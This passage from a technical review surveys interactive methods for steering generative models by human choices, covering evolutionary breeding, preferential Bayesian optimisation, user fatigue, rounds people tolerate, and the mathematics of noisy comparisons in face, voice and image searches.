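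In each round, the program plays five voices: the current one, and versions one and two steps away in each direction along a single principal component. The listener picks the one closest to the target. After going through all 16 components, the program halves the step and goes through them again. In the first pass, one step is a standard deviation of that component among real speakers, so the listener can move up to two standard deviations either way. The second pass allows a move of up to one more standard deviation. The search stops after two passes, or 32 rounds.

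In 97.7% of simulated runs with slightly unreliable choices, the search produced a voice as similar to the target as many recordings of the same speaker are to each other. The rate was 87.5% for voices from a different collection, but only 15% for one of those voices. Five people then searched for four voices each. They could replay the target and had up to three attempts per voice. Six listeners rated how similar the results were to the targets on a scale from 0 to 100. The starting voices averaged 41, the voices people found 73, and the best possible reconstructions from the 16 components 81. The searches therefore achieved about four-fifths of the possible improvement, though they began from voices that had already led to success in simulation.

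Changing one component at a time makes the differences easy to hear, but it can fail when settings depend on each other. If a voice sounds right only when pitch and brightness rise together, raising either one alone makes it worse, so the listener will keep the current voice. Unlike SwipeGANSpace's separate models, a Gaussian process over all the settings can represent this dependence.

### Mapping a region instead of finding a point

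Someone designing a character may want to know the whole range of voices that would suit it, which sampling methods aim to find. In Markov chain Monte Carlo with People, a person compares the current candidate with a random variation of it, and the winner becomes the current candidate. This loop is nearly the same as VoiceX's, except that the researcher keeps every candidate along the way, not just the last.

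The method relies on inconsistency in people's choices, which slows down an optimiser but allows a sampler to map the region. Harrison, Adolfi and colleagues (2020), in *Gibbs Sampling with People*, show that if choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula with utilities f(x) multiplied by a constant γ, the search eventually visits each setting in proportion to e^(γf(x)). If this value is three times as high for one voice as for another, the first voice wins 75% of their comparisons and the search spends three times as long on it. For a perfectly consistent person, γ would be very large, and the search would settle on the best voice.

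Gibbs Sampling with People replaces the choice between two options with a slider. The person moves the slider to the best position for one setting, then does the same for another setting in the next round. When the person makes few errors, this becomes coordinate descent. Averaging several people's slider positions reduces the error, so a researcher can use it to shift the method from mapping preferences toward finding the best settings.

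Harrison and colleagues compared sliders with pairwise choices by having 422 people search for the colours of words such as "lavender" and "chocolate". Other people then rated how well the colours matched the words. Sliders produced better matches in fewer rounds, even after allowing for the longer time each slider took. Averaging ten people's slider positions in each round improved the ratings further. However, colour has only three settings to adjust. Each search also passed from person to person, so the results reflect a shared idea of lavender rather than one person's.

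*VoiceMe* used the slider method to fit voices to pictures of faces. Each slider changed one of 10 voice components, and the program averaged three people's answers before moving to the next slider. Over 22 rounds, a separate group's ratings of how well the voices matched real faces rose from 2.7 to 4.0 out of 5. The gains were smaller for cartoons and painted portraits. Each voice took 66 slider answers, which is manageable for a crowd but a lot for one person. Averaging also pushes the result toward what people agree on, so the finished voices are a poorer guide to how much variety each face would allow.

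### How the alternatives compare with evolution

| System | Settings searched | Task in each round | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| PrefGen | 2 | Choose between two faces | 30, simulated |
| Melody search | 4 | Pick the best of five melodies | About 20, simulated |
| SwipeGANSpace | 4 or 16 | Compare a new face with the last | Up to 49 |
| MultiBO | A geometric warp | Pick from four images | 50 |
| Voice coordinate descent | 16 | Pick the closest of five voices | Up to 32 |
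| VoiceMe | 10 | Set one slider, three people per round | 22 |

Even a perfect model of a person's preferences could save only about two-thirds of the choices that mutation needs at its best step size. In a space of 10 settings, halving the distance to a target means shrinking the region where it could be by a factor of 2¹⁰, which takes at least 10 choices because each choice gives at most one bit. The idealised search with one parent and one child needs about 30. The saving could be larger in practice, because a real program rarely has the best step size and because a model can discover that a person cares about only a few of the settings.

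Neither approach works well with hundreds of independent settings, and the systems in the table all search a much smaller space than the generator offers. Evolution's performance declines gradually as settings are added, since it can blend two parents without estimating the effect of any setting. A Gaussian process with a million inputs and 50 answers would have far too little data to learn the person's preferences.

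Computing delay depends more on the generator than on the search. A Gaussian process can handle a few hundred candidates quickly, although selection rules that refit the model for every possible pair take much longer. Erarslan, Sevilla Salcedo and colleagues (2025) observe in *Consecutive Preferential Bayesian Optimization* that existing methods ignore the resources needed to produce candidates, and they extend the method to account for them. With a slow image generator, this could mean comparing a new picture with several existing ones before making another. Evolutionary search has a small advantage because a program can prepare its new random candidates while the person is still deciding.

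The approaches differ most in how they treat old answers. A fitted model normally assumes that one fixed utility underlies every choice. A mistaken click therefore does less harm, since later answers can outweigh it, but the model is less able to adapt when someone changes their mind, as some SwipeGANSpace users did. VoiceX has no old answers to outweigh, so it adapts at once to a new preference.

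No one seems to have published a test in which people steer the same generator by both breeding and preferential Bayesian optimisation. Takagi and Pallez compared evolutionary methods only with each other, using simulated users. Nakashima and colleagues compared their bandit method with ordinary Bayesian optimisation and random images. *How to Capture Human Preference* (2025) benchmarks preferential Bayesian methods on a robot arm that pushes a block to a target, with an expert choosing between attempts.

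The closest thing to a direct test of whether a model of utility beats random variation is MultiBO's comparison with DEMON, a method that makes random changes to a diffusion model's noise and can take a person's choices as its score. DEMON stopped improving after about 30 rounds, and volunteers gave its images an average rank of 2.67, against 1.31 for MultiBO's (lower is better). But MultiBO searched a small set of warps rather than the noise. Since it did much worse when it searched latent numbers, much of its lead may come from the smaller space and not from the model of utility. An evolutionary search over the same warps, with the same four images per screen, would show how much the model contributes.

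## How many rounds people will sit through

A search has to come close to its target before the person stops answering. Information theory sets a lower limit on how many answers that takes, and user studies suggest roughly how many answers a person will give.

### The fewest answers that could be enough

Suppose the search must narrow the target's position to a tenth of the original range in every setting. Picking one of ten intervals takes log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits per setting. Each pairwise choice provides at most 1 bit, so the search needs at least 7 choices for 2 settings, 34 for 10 and 67 for 20.

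Other formats can carry more per round. If a person can answer in m different ways, the answer carries at most log₂ m bits. There are 24 ways to rank four candidates and 1,140 ways to pick three of twenty, which gives these minimums:

| Answer | Most it can carry | Rounds for 2 settings | For 10 | For 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose between two | 1 bit | 7 | 34 | 67 |
| Pick the best of four | 2 bits | 4 | 17 | 34 |
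| Pick the best of twenty | 4.3 bits | 2 | 8 | 16 |
| Rank four | 4.6 bits | 2 | 8 | 15 |
| Pick three of twenty | 10.2 bits | 1 | 4 | 7 |

Real searches need more rounds than this, partly because a choice gives the most information only when every option is equally likely to be picked. If a mutation beats its parent one time in five, comparing the two gives 0.72 bits instead of 1. If 18 of 20 pictures are obviously wrong, picking the best one gives about 1 bit instead of 4.3.

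Breeding also wastes much of the information in the person's answers. In the idealised search with one parent and one child, halving the distance to the target took about 30 rounds with 10 settings. A tenfold reduction would take about 100 rounds, three times the minimum. With 20 settings and 18 pictures on each screen, the same reduction would take about 28 screens, when 16 could in principle be enough. Both estimates assume the best step size and a person who never makes a mistake.

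A slider response can give several bits of information, since the person can stop in many places, but the slider covers only one line through the space. *Efficient Visual Appearance Optimization by Learning from Prior Preferences* notes that searching many settings with a single slider typically takes many rounds. An earlier slider system, Sequential-Line, kept to six settings and relied on crowd-sourced answers in its user study.

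A less demanding goal, such as narrowing each setting to a quarter of its range, reduces the minimum number of pairwise choices for 10 settings from 34 to 20.

### How many answers people give

Takagi's limit of 10 or 20 generations can mean very different amounts of work. Ten generations take ten screens in Deep Interactive Evolution, but they took 280 choices in face sculpting.

Most studies fix the number of rounds in advance, so they don't measure how long people would have continued. *Learning Feasibility-Aware Latent Spaces for Preference-Based Exploration of Procedural Automotive Wheel Designs* (2026) had 40 people match target car wheels by picking the best of four designs. Each target took 20 rounds, and each person made 200 choices in each of two conditions. For *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (2026), 20 paid participants each compared 600 pairs of app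 screens, taking breaks when they wanted.

In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) asked 76 people to recreate photos with an image generator. Participants wrote a description of each photo, then typed answers to an assistant's questions. They could stop at any point, up to a limit of 15 answers. They typically gave three per photo, even though they were offered a bonus for good results.

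| Study | Task | Who decided when to stop | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Select speech with the right emotion | The person | Usually 3 rounds or fewer |
| Pranav M R and colleagues | Type answers about a photo | The person, up to 15 answers | Median of 3 answers |
| Ou and colleagues | Choose between two summaries | The person, after four fixed rounds and up to 20 | About 7 rounds |
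| Ou and colleagues | Choose between two versions of a photo | The same | About 9.5 rounds |
| Secretan and colleagues | Breed a picture and publish it | The person | Median of 11 generations, mean of 20.3 |
| Bontrager and colleagues | Breed a shoe or a face | The person, after a request for at least 10 generations | Mean of 12.7 generations |
| *Learning Feasibility-Aware Latent Spaces* | Pick the best of four wheels | The researchers | 20 rounds per target |
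| Ibáñez-Berganza and colleagues | Choose between two faces | The researchers | 280 choices |
| *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* | Compare two app screens | The researchers | 600 choices |

People will make the larger numbers of choices when a study requires it, but someone using a voice generator at home has no such reason to make 600.

People stop when they are satisfied as well as when they run out of patience, so the smaller numbers reflect both. *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (2025) told participants to give feedback until they found a satisfactory image, so a short session could mean that the search worked well or that the person lowered their standards.

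Pranav M R and colleagues found evidence that satisfaction matters. They had simulated impatient users by drawing a limit p for each conversation from

P(p ≤ b) = (b/B)^1.5,

where B is the largest number of questions allowed. With B = 10, about 35% of simulated users stop by the fifth question. The simulation sets this limit before the conversation begins, so better questions can't change it. But real people answered fewer questions when the assistant asked better ones. The researchers suggest that people may stop once they feel they have communicated enough.

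Picbreeder's averages probably overstate how long a typical visitor would continue, since they include only published images and leave out abandoned attempts. The site had over 85,000 visits in its first three years and about 7,500 published images, more than 2,500 of them from one user. Secretan and colleagues report that most visitors only looked. They added a button for starting immediately without an account because many people were leaving before breeding anything.

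Ten pairwise choices, about as many as people freely made in the photo task, carry at most 10 bits. That can cut the range of each of three settings to a tenth, but with 20 settings it cuts each range by only about 30%. A program that offers pairs to ordinary users therefore needs either very few settings or a starting point already close to what the user wants.

### What makes people tired

Time is part of the burden. At the speed of *Diffusion Crossover*, a person would wait 13 to 17 minutes for 20 screens. Listening to the clips for 67 comparisons takes 11 minutes if each clip is a five-second voice recording. Choosing between two faces is much faster, and participants in the face-sculpting study spent about five seconds on each choice.

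Candidates also become more alike as a search converges, which makes the choices harder and less rewarding. Bontrager and colleagues asked their volunteers to pick a favourite from the images they had selected during the search. On average, the favourite face came 79% of the way through and the favourite shoe 56%. A random pick from 13 generations would come 54% of the way through on average, so the later generations of shoes seem to have added almost nothing. Many volunteers had found their shoe within a few generations and continued only because they had been asked to complete ten. Most also stopped at about ten generations with the faces, so we can't tell from this experiment how much longer the faces would have kept improving.

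Hall and Yaman (2024), in *Collaborative Interactive Evolution of Art in the Latent Space*, found signs that people like novelty. Five people rated 15 computer-generated artworks in each of 25 generations. When two images were too similar, the program replaced one with a new image. Of the 17 new images, 14 scored above the average rating, even though breeding was steadily raising that average and should usually have left new images below it. An automatic scorer had adjusted each new image before people saw it, but in a separate test people preferred the adjusted images only 51% of the time, so the appeal probably came from novelty. In a search with a fixed target, a new image could relieve boredom without bringing the person closer to the target.

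*User Fatigue in Interactive Evolutionary Computation* attributes fatigue to the effort of answering consistently with one's preferences, and warns that a tired user will probably mislead the search. This is a particular problem at the end of a search, when the differences between candidates are smallest.

The number of rounds people complete doesn't show when they stop paying attention. Ou and colleagues excluded over 40% of their online participants after checking for hasty or inconsistent answers, but some of them may have been careless from the start. A more direct test would show people the same pair early and late in a session and measure how often their answers change, allowing for changes that happen even when they aren't tired.

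### Getting more from each answer

A typed answer can carry more than 1 bit. "A brick house with a green door" settles several details at once, if the assistant asks the right question. Pranav M R and colleagues trained a language model to ask such questions. They removed details from full descriptions of photos, let the model question a simulated user, and rewarded it for the share of missing details it recovered. With one question allowed per missing detail, the untrained model recovered 28% of the details and the trained one 78%.

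The improvement carried over to real people. They gave an average of 4.9 answers to the untrained assistant and 2.8 to the trained one, and the time per photo fell from 8.9 minutes to 7.3. With the trained assistant, the final images also moved nearly twice as far toward the photo, by an automatic measure of similarity.

But the trained assistant's questions were about 21 words longer, and people's answers were about 17 words longer. Each conversation therefore involved more reading and writing despite having fewer rounds, with 267 words compared with 195. Participants could also look at the photo throughout, whereas someone with only a voice in mind may be unable to answer such questions in words.

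### Letting a model answer for the person

A learned stand-in is a model that imitates a person's judgement and scores candidates in their place. If the person judges one generation in five and the stand-in scores the rest, the person can guide 50 generations by judging ten screens.

According to Pei and Takagi's *Research Progress Survey on Interactive Evolutionary Computation* (2018), the main difficulty is that a neural network needs many examples to learn someone's preferences, but a short search provides few and may end before the model is ready. Until then, the program can use a stored model of an earlier user, choosing the one whose scores best match the current user's first answers. This works best when users have similar preferences; otherwise, the borrowed model can steer the search toward someone else's target.

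Stand-in models also take some control away from the person. *Controllable Exploration of a Design Space via Interactive Quality Diversity* (2023) notes that the person's choices have a less immediate effect when a model guides the generations between answers. The model can also follow the latest choices too closely or not closely enough.

Pei and Takagi describe a safer way to use a model. The program fits a simple curve with one peak to the scores so far, then replaces the worst candidate with one from the peak. If the curve is wrong, the new candidate takes up only the place in the population that the worst one would have filled.

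In *Reducing User Fatigue in Interactive Genetic Algorithms by Evaluation of Population Subsets*, Quiroz, Louis and colleagues describe a program that keeps 100 candidates but shows the user only a small sample every few generations. The user picks the best, or the best and the worst, and the program estimates every other candidate's score from its similarity to those picks, without training a model. In simulations, this required a tenth as many judgements as a standard search in which the user evaluates a whole small population every generation.

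The simulated task suited this method very well. The goal was to get as many ones as possible in a string of 100 zeros and ones. Each position contributes separately, so resemblance to a good string is a reliable sign of quality. Resemblance would be a poor guide to something like the Picbreeder skull. The method also never scores a candidate above the person's pick, so it can't identify an unseen candidate that is better. In earlier work on screen layouts and floor plans, Quiroz and colleagues combined people's choices with a computed score, which accounted for much of the improvement.

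A stand-in's scores can also rise steadily without people seeing an improvement. Hall and Yaman repeated their art experiment with an automatic aesthetic scorer instead of the five raters, and the scores rose. But when 31 other people compared the best results with random images from the same generator, they preferred the evolved images only 49% of the time, compared with 60% for images evolved using human ratings. Even 60% is a modest gain for 25 generations, though the random images were already fairly attractive.

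### Sharing the search with other people

Branching lets Picbreeder users share a long search. The average published image took 151 generations, including those of its ancestors. Only 2% of the 763 top-rated images took 20 generations or fewer. In one example, breeding a landscape from scratch took 40 generations, while breeding another from an existing landscape took 14, because the new image inherited the existing one's shoreline and skyline.

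More generations did not reliably produce better pictures. Among images with at least one rating, the correlation between rating and total generations was 0.09. Branching mainly let people reach more complicated images than one person would have had the patience to breed.

Hall and Yaman had five people guide the search together, but this did not reduce the work for each person. All five rated every image, so each gave 375 ratings over the 25 generations. Averaging the ratings made the search less dependent on one person's taste, but it also hid strong disagreement. One image received scores ranging from 1 to 10, so its average is a poor guide to whether any particular person would want it.

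Sharing the work among several people doesn't suit a target that exists only in one person's mind. A Picbreeder user can continue breeding a face that someone else started, but doesn't know whose face that person was trying to make. Sharing is more practical when everyone can see the target, as in *VoiceMe*, where a crowd fitted voices to photographs.

### Predicting taste from earlier ratings

Another option is to collect a person's ratings once and reuse them for many images. Maerten, Verwiebe and colleagues (2026), in *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste*, gathered about 70,000 ratings of some 5,000 generated images, each rated by 15 people. They trained a network to predict a rating from the image, its prompt and information about the person, such as age and experience of art. For a new user, the program takes 15 images that the user has rated, finds the five people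 in its training data with the most similar taste, and combines what it learned about them.

The predictor can then guide a search over prompts. A language model writes 20 versions of a prompt, an image generator draws them, and the program keeps the version with the highest predicted rating as the basis for the next 20. After five repetitions, the program has produced 100 images without asking the user another question.

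For new users, the predictor identified which of two images the person had rated higher 66% of the time. The best generic scorer, which makes the same prediction for everyone, was right 64% of the time, and guessing would be right 50% of the time. Excluding pairs with similar ratings raised the predictor's accuracy to nearly 80%. But on pairs that two people had ranked in opposite orders, its accuracy for new users was only 55%.

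A program that predicts a person's choices correctly 66% of the time provides about 0.08 bits per comparison, while a person who never makes a mistake provides 1 bit. The program can make thousands of comparisons, but they don't add up in the same way as the person's answers, because the program repeats its mistakes about that person's taste.

Maerten and colleagues also tested whether the searches produced images that people preferred, using 18 prompts and six people from the training data. According to the fitted scores, a person would choose an image tailored to them over the original about 57% of the time. They would choose an image tailored to someone else about 53% of the time, so some of the benefit came from general appeal. They would choose images optimised with two generic scorers only 42% and 37% of the time, respectively.

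This is a favourable test for the predictor, because it already had ratings from these six people. Participants in the original study had each rated 365 images on average, far more answers than people chose to give in any of the searches in the table. That effort could be worthwhile for someone who makes hundreds of images. Even then, past ratings can show that a person likes warm light and low camera angles, but not which face they want to reconstruct in a particular search.

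## When some choices are random errors

A person steering a search will sometimes pick the candidate they value less. They may press the wrong button or stop listening for a moment, which can happen however different the two candidates are. They can also misjudge which of two similar candidates they prefer, and this becomes more common as the search succeeds, because the candidates become more alike.

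### Why the last choices are the least reliable

The table uses Thurstone's model with a standard deviation of 0.5 for the random error in each candidate's utility.

| Difference in utility | Chance of a correct choice | Average utility lost per choice | Answers needed for a majority that is right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92% | 0.08 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 76% | 0.12 | 9 |
| 0.25 | 64% | 0.09 | 33 |
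| 0.1 | 56% | 0.04 | 210 |
| 0.05 | 53% | 0.02 | 850 |

If a single answer is right with probability p, the last column is roughly 2.7 × p(1 − p) / (p − ½)². Halving a small difference in utility halves the amount by which p exceeds ½, so reaching the same confidence takes four times as many answers.

As the search approaches the target, the difference in utility between two options can shrink faster than the distance. Suppose utility is minus the squared distance to the target, and the person is comparing a parent with a child 25% closer. When the parent is 2 units away, the utilities differ by 1.75 and the person is right 99% of the time. At 1 unit the difference is 0.44 and they are right 73% of the time, and at half a unit it is 0.11 and they are right 56% of the time. Each halving of the distance divides the difference by four, which eventually multiplies the number of answers needed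 by sixteen.

A mistake between two nearly equal options does little harm, though. When the difference is 0.1, someone who answers once loses 0.04 on average, and asking 210 times would prevent almost all of that loss. The average loss is greatest when the difference is about 0.5, because a difference that size matters and people can still misjudge it.

### Where the search stops getting closer

Small mistakes add up because most mutations move away from the target. With 10 settings and the best step size, only 28% of children are nearer the target than their parent. Someone choosing at random would accept half of all children, and 72% of those would take the search farther from the target. The search stops improving at the distance where the person can still tell better from worse just well enough to offset these losses.

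That distance is easy to estimate for a program that keeps each round's winner and makes small mutations. Let r be the distance to the target, d the number of settings, σ the noise per candidate and s the length of a mutation. The mutation changes the squared distance by some amount Δ, which averages s², while Δ² averages about 4r²s²/d. For small changes, the person accepts the child with probability ½ − Δ/(2σ√π). The average change per round is therefore

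½s² − 2r²s² / (dσ√π),

which is zero when r = ½√(dσ√π).

With σ = 0.5 and 10 settings, the floor is about 1.5. If the settings follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, a random first candidate is about 4.4 from the target, so the search covers two-thirds of the distance and then wanders. More rounds don't lower the floor. Larger mutations hardly help either, because they are easier to judge but land farther away. Halving the noise lowers the floor by only 29%. The exact figures depend on the assumed utilities, but any program that keeps only the latest winner will wander.

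The floor does no harm if it lies within the range of outputs the person would accept. Murray and colleagues estimated this range for facial expressions from all the faces each person selected during a search, an average of 47 per emotion. On their measure of spread, the range was widest for anger, at 3.8, and narrowest for happiness, at 2.6. People with a wide range for one emotion tended to have a wide range for the others, though the correlations were only 0.12 to 0.26 after allowing for how many faces they selected. The same amount of noise could therefore disappoint some people but not others. These ranges probably overstate what people would accept as a final result, since they include early selections made before better faces were available.

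### One wrong click

A mistake involving a mutation usually sets the search back one step, but a mistake involving a random newcomer can undo the whole search. A VoiceX user hears a newcomer in 20% of rounds. If the user wrongly prefers it to the parent in 5% of those rounds, the chance of losing the parent is 0.20 × 0.05 = 1% per round, or 1 − 0.99³⁰ = 26% over 30 rounds. Losing the parent early does little damage, but there is a 10% chance of losing it in the last ten rounds, when little time is left to recover.

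Most of these errors would have to be slips rather than misjudgements. With noise of 0.5, a newcomer wins at least 5% of the time through misjudgement only if its utility is within about 1.2 of the parent's, and late in a search a random voice is usually much further below the parent than that.

Slips are easy to catch by asking again. The program could show the pair again whenever a newcomer wins, and replace the parent only if the newcomer wins both times. If slips are independent, the chance of losing the parent over 30 rounds falls from 26% to 1.5%. Late in a search, when newcomers are rarely better than the parent, this adds less than one question on average. It also rejects some good newcomers, since one that wins 90% of its comparisons would win twice in a row only 81% of the time.

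### How well people repeat their own results

Two people may finish a search with different faces because they wanted different things, because one or both chose inconsistently, or because the program generated different random mutations for each of them. Researchers have tried to separate these causes by replacing the person with a simulation and by asking people to repeat the search.

In *Subjectivity and complexity of facial attractiveness*, 95 people each sculpted a population of 28 faces, which gradually clustered in one part of the space. When the researchers ran the same algorithm with random choices, the faces didn't cluster, so the clustering came from people's choices. In this algorithm, only a face's own child can replace it, so random choices don't make the population more uniform. A program that breeds from a few selected parents would make its candidates more alike even if the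 person picked those parents blindly, so clustering alone wouldn't show that the person's preferences had caused it.

Six participants each ran the search six times, starting from new random faces each time. Two populations produced by the same person differed by an average of 0.0067 of the face's length per coordinate, or about 1.2 mm on an average woman's face. Across all participants, the coordinates varied by about 0.018, or 3.2 mm. Two faces by the same person were closer than two faces by different people 79% of the time, where 50% would mean personal taste made no difference. Taste therefore had a clear effect, but even after 280 choices, chance outweighed it in about a fifth of comparisons. People whose favourites were close to the average face were especially hard to tell apart.

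The algorithm caused some of the inconsistency. A person's repeated searches agreed more closely when the population grew from 10 faces to 20 and then 28. Some of this improvement may have come from the extra choices a larger population requires.

In the expression-breeding study by Binetti and colleagues, the variety of faces the 336 participants selected stopped changing within seven screens, or about five minutes. To find out how much results would vary by chance, the researchers ran 500 simulated searches aimed at the average expression for each emotion. In 94% of all pairs of participants, the two people's faces differed by more than the simulation's mean. The figure ranged from 91% for happiness to 95% for anger and sadness.

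Random variation alone would exceed its own mean about half the time, so 94% is strong evidence that the algorithm doesn't explain all the differences. But this doesn't mean that 94% of the differences reflect taste. Some could come from human mistakes, which the simulation leaves out because its chooser always followed the same rule.

The algorithm can miss its target even when every choice is consistent. Roubtsova, Parsons and colleagues (2021) tested it in *EmoGen*, the technical report on this face tool, using a simulated chooser and a target with a single facial control. They measured the error as a cosine distance, which is 0 for two expressions with the same mix of controls and 1 for two with no controls in common. After 10 generations, the average distance was 0.43 when the search began with random faces and 0.47 when it began with a fixed set. Making the chooser select exactly three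 faces per generation reduced the random-start average only to 0.41. A target with a single control may be unusually hard to reach because mutation keeps switching on others, but the result shows that a search can converge without reaching its target.

*Using genetic algorithms to uncover individual differences* (Carlisi, Reed and colleagues, 2021) measured the human inconsistency that the simulations leave out. It used an earlier version of the tool, with 42 controls and six generations. Sixty people did the search, then repeated it about 30 minutes later and again after 30 to 45 days.

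The reliability is lower than the abstract's word "high" suggests. For each face, the researchers calculated the distance from the average face for that emotion, then estimated how much of the variation in this distance came from lasting differences between people. The reported shares run from 42% for anger to 59% for happiness. According to the paper's F statistics, these figures describe the average of a person's three searches. For a single search, the same statistics give only 19% for anger and 31% to 32% for the other emotions.

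Comparing the faces directly gives a similar result. Faces by the same person were more alike than faces by different people, but the correlations were tiny, from 0.010 to 0.048. With three searches by each of 60 people, those correlations imply that two happy faces by the same person were closer than two by different people about 63% of the time, and only 53% to 55% of the time for the other emotions. The face sculptors' figure was much higher, at 79%, but they had made 280 choices about 10 settings, while these participants had filled in six screens to control 42 settings.

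Carlisi and colleagues found no significant difference in repeatability between waiting 30 minutes and waiting a month or more, so random choices and random mutations are a more likely explanation for the inconsistency than a slow change in taste. The true repeatability may be even lower, because the first screen came from a preselected set of faces. The researchers recommend testing with a different set each time.

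### The mathematics of noisy comparisons

Jamieson, Nowak and Recht (2012), in *Query Complexity of Derivative-Free Optimization*, worked out how quickly any program can improve when it learns only from unreliable comparisons. Their examples include fitting glasses or a hearing aid by asking "better or worse?" They assume that utility has a single rounded peak and that the person answers correctly with a probability of at least

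½ + min(δ₀, μ|f(x) − f(y)|^(κ−1)).

Here f(x) and f(y) are the two utilities, and μ and δ₀ are constants. The exponent κ determines how the person's reliability changes as the utilities get closer. If κ = 1, the person is equally reliable however small the difference, as when all their errors are slips. Thurstone's model corresponds to κ = 2, where the person's advantage over guessing shrinks in proportion to the difference.

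With κ = 1, the gap between the current utility and the best possible one can shrink exponentially with the number of answers. With κ = 2, no program can guarantee a gap smaller than a constant times √(n/T), where n is the number of settings and T the number of answers, so halving the gap takes at least four times as many answers. If utility depends on squared distance to the target, halving that distance takes sixteen times as many. A search that has used 20 answers could then need 320 to get twice as close.

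This limit describes the worst case after many answers, so it can't predict what one person will achieve in 20 rounds. Jamieson and colleagues found that noisy numerical scores have the same limit, so asking for ratings instead of choices wouldn't remove it.

The proof confines the candidates to a region that shrinks as the number of answers grows, so the program can never ask about two very different outputs. A program without this restriction may do better.

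Their own method is a form of coordinate descent that picks the next setting at random and repeatedly halves the range that could contain its best value. To avoid getting stuck on an exact tie, it tests several points spaced along the range, because if two of three equally spaced points are equally good, the third must be noticeably different. It also repeats each question until the answer is clear. This rule doesn't require knowing how reliable the person is, but it is far too slow for a person to use. If they are right 56% of the time, its guarantee allows for about 2,400 answers to a single question at 95% confidence. The researchers acknowledge that more efficient rules exist.

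A ranking can supply many comparisons at once. *Zeroth-Order Optimization Meets Human Feedback* (Tang, Rybin and Chang, 2023) uses rankings to estimate which direction to move the settings to improve the output. The program makes several random variations of the current settings and asks the person to rank the best of them. For every pair whose order this ranking determines, it subtracts the loser's random change from the winner's. It then averages these differences and moves the settings in the direction of the average.

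In tests with 100 settings, ranking 10 variations worked better than picking the best of 100, even though the ranking gives only 45 pairs and the single pick gives 99. The same winner appears in all 99 pairs, so its irrelevant peculiarities never average out.

Tang and colleagues also used the method on the starting noise of Stable Diffusion and did the image ranking themselves. They report that one picture gained more accurate fingers and eyes, and another gained the orange juice that the prompt asked for. Their proof assumes that every ranking is correct, so only their experiments show that the method can tolerate mistakes.

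Ye (2025), in *Explicit and Non-asymptotic Query Complexities of Rank-Based Zeroth-order Algorithm*, accounts for noise in the proof. The program ranks a set of random variations, then subtracts the average change in the worst quarter from the average change in the best quarter. Ye proves that this method needs at most a constant factor more candidates than the best known methods that use noisy scores. When utility has a single rounded peak, halving the remaining gap takes about twice as many candidates, rather than four times as many.

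This is consistent with the earlier limit because the noise is different. Ye lets the person's standard vary between screens but assumes that they apply it perfectly within each one. A listener might favour slightly brighter voices in one round and darker ones in the next, and these variations would average out. The proof doesn't cover wrong clicks or misjudged pairs within a screen, so it is too optimistic for searches in which people make such mistakes.

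### Repeating a question or widening it

Repeating every question works well against slips. If someone presses the wrong button 10% of the time, no matter how different the candidates are, a majority of three answers is right 97% of the time. Repetition helps much less when the candidates are hard to choose between. In a program that keeps each round's winner, asking every question three times lowers the floor by only 18%, and asking nine times lowers it by 36%. These figures also assume that the answers are independent, but someone who remembers their first answer may repeat it.

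A better use of the extra effort is to ask about a larger difference. Suppose that the current pitch is x, the ideal pitch is t, and utility is minus the squared distance between them. Instead of comparing x with a slight mutation, the program plays one voice at x + h and another at x − h. Their utilities differ by

(x − h − t)² − (x + h − t)² = 4h(t − x).

If the current pitch is 0.25 too low, voices pitched 0.1 above and below it differ in utility by 0.1, and the person's choice points the program in the right direction 56% of the time. Voices pitched 1 unit above and below it differ in utility by 1, and the choice is right 92% of the time. Asking once about the wider pair is more reliable than asking 100 times about the narrower pair.

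The program should use the answer only to choose a direction, then move the current pitch a little that way. It shouldn't adopt the winning voice, which may be much too high. Making the mutations larger doesn't avoid this problem on its own, because the program then has to keep whichever large change wins. As the search gets closer, the difference between the two voices still shrinks, but in proportion to the distance instead of its square. Halving the distance therefore takes about four times as many answers, rather than sixteen.

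Tang and colleagues' method also sets the size of the variations it shows separately from the size of the move it makes. In theory, small variations give a more accurate estimate of the uphill direction, but the researchers advise keeping them large enough for people to tell apart. After estimating a direction, the program can show the current output alongside the results of several moves of different lengths. The person then picks the best, or keeps the current output if none of the moves improves it.

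Comparing candidates that are far apart also has risks. If utility falls faster on one side of the target than on the other, even a correct choice may move the search in the wrong direction. The candidates may also fall outside the region where the generator works properly, or be so far from the target that both seem equally wrong. A sensible width lets the person hear a clear difference and still have a reason to prefer one voice.

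### Averaging over several candidates

Averaging limits the effect of any one mistaken choice. If a program averages five selected faces and one was a mistake, that face contributes only a fifth of the result. On a screen of 20, Ye's method would likewise average the five best and the five worst, so the exact order of the ten in the middle wouldn't matter.

Averaging works only if the errors are largely independent. Averaging the last five winners in a VoiceX search wouldn't help much, because each is a small change to the one before it and inherits most of its errors. The 28 faces in the sculpting study are better suited to averaging because each came from its own series of duels.

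Averaging can also produce something the person doesn't want. Someone who likes both a round, childlike face and a long, angular one may dislike the face halfway between them. Showing the average as one more candidate is safer than replacing the others with it.

### Whether to test the winner again

Programs that use scores can either keep a parent's first score or rescore the parent in every round. *Analyzing Evolutionary Optimization in Noisy Environments* (2013) notes that rescoring might smooth out the noise but slows the search, and that it was not yet clear whether rescoring was useful. Many later analyses assumed that the program rescores the parent.

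In *Evolutionary Algorithms Are Significantly More Robust to Noise When They Ignore It* (2024), Antipov and Doerr proved that this can be harmful. Their test problem scores a string of n ones and zeros by the number of ones before the first zero. The program keeps one parent and replaces it if a mutated child scores at least as well. Noise sometimes flips a random digit before the program calculates a score.

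If the program scores the parent again every round, it works only if errors are very rare, on the order of one in 2,000 scores for a string of 100 digits. If it keeps the parent's first score instead, it still succeeds when half of all scores contain an error. The proven upper bound on its average running time is then only about six times the bound without noise.

This is because a good parent has to score well on every new test. A long run of ones has many digits where a single flip would ruin the score, and one bad score is enough for a worse child to replace the parent. A stored score can also be wrong, but Antipov and Doerr show that the program usually recovers by finding a child that is truly good enough to match that score.

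Their problem is unusually sensitive to errors, because one wrong digit near the start removes almost the whole score. When the score is the total number of ones, a program that rescores its parent can tolerate roughly n times as much noise. A person's judgement of a voice is probably closer to this second case, since a small flaw rarely makes a voice worthless.

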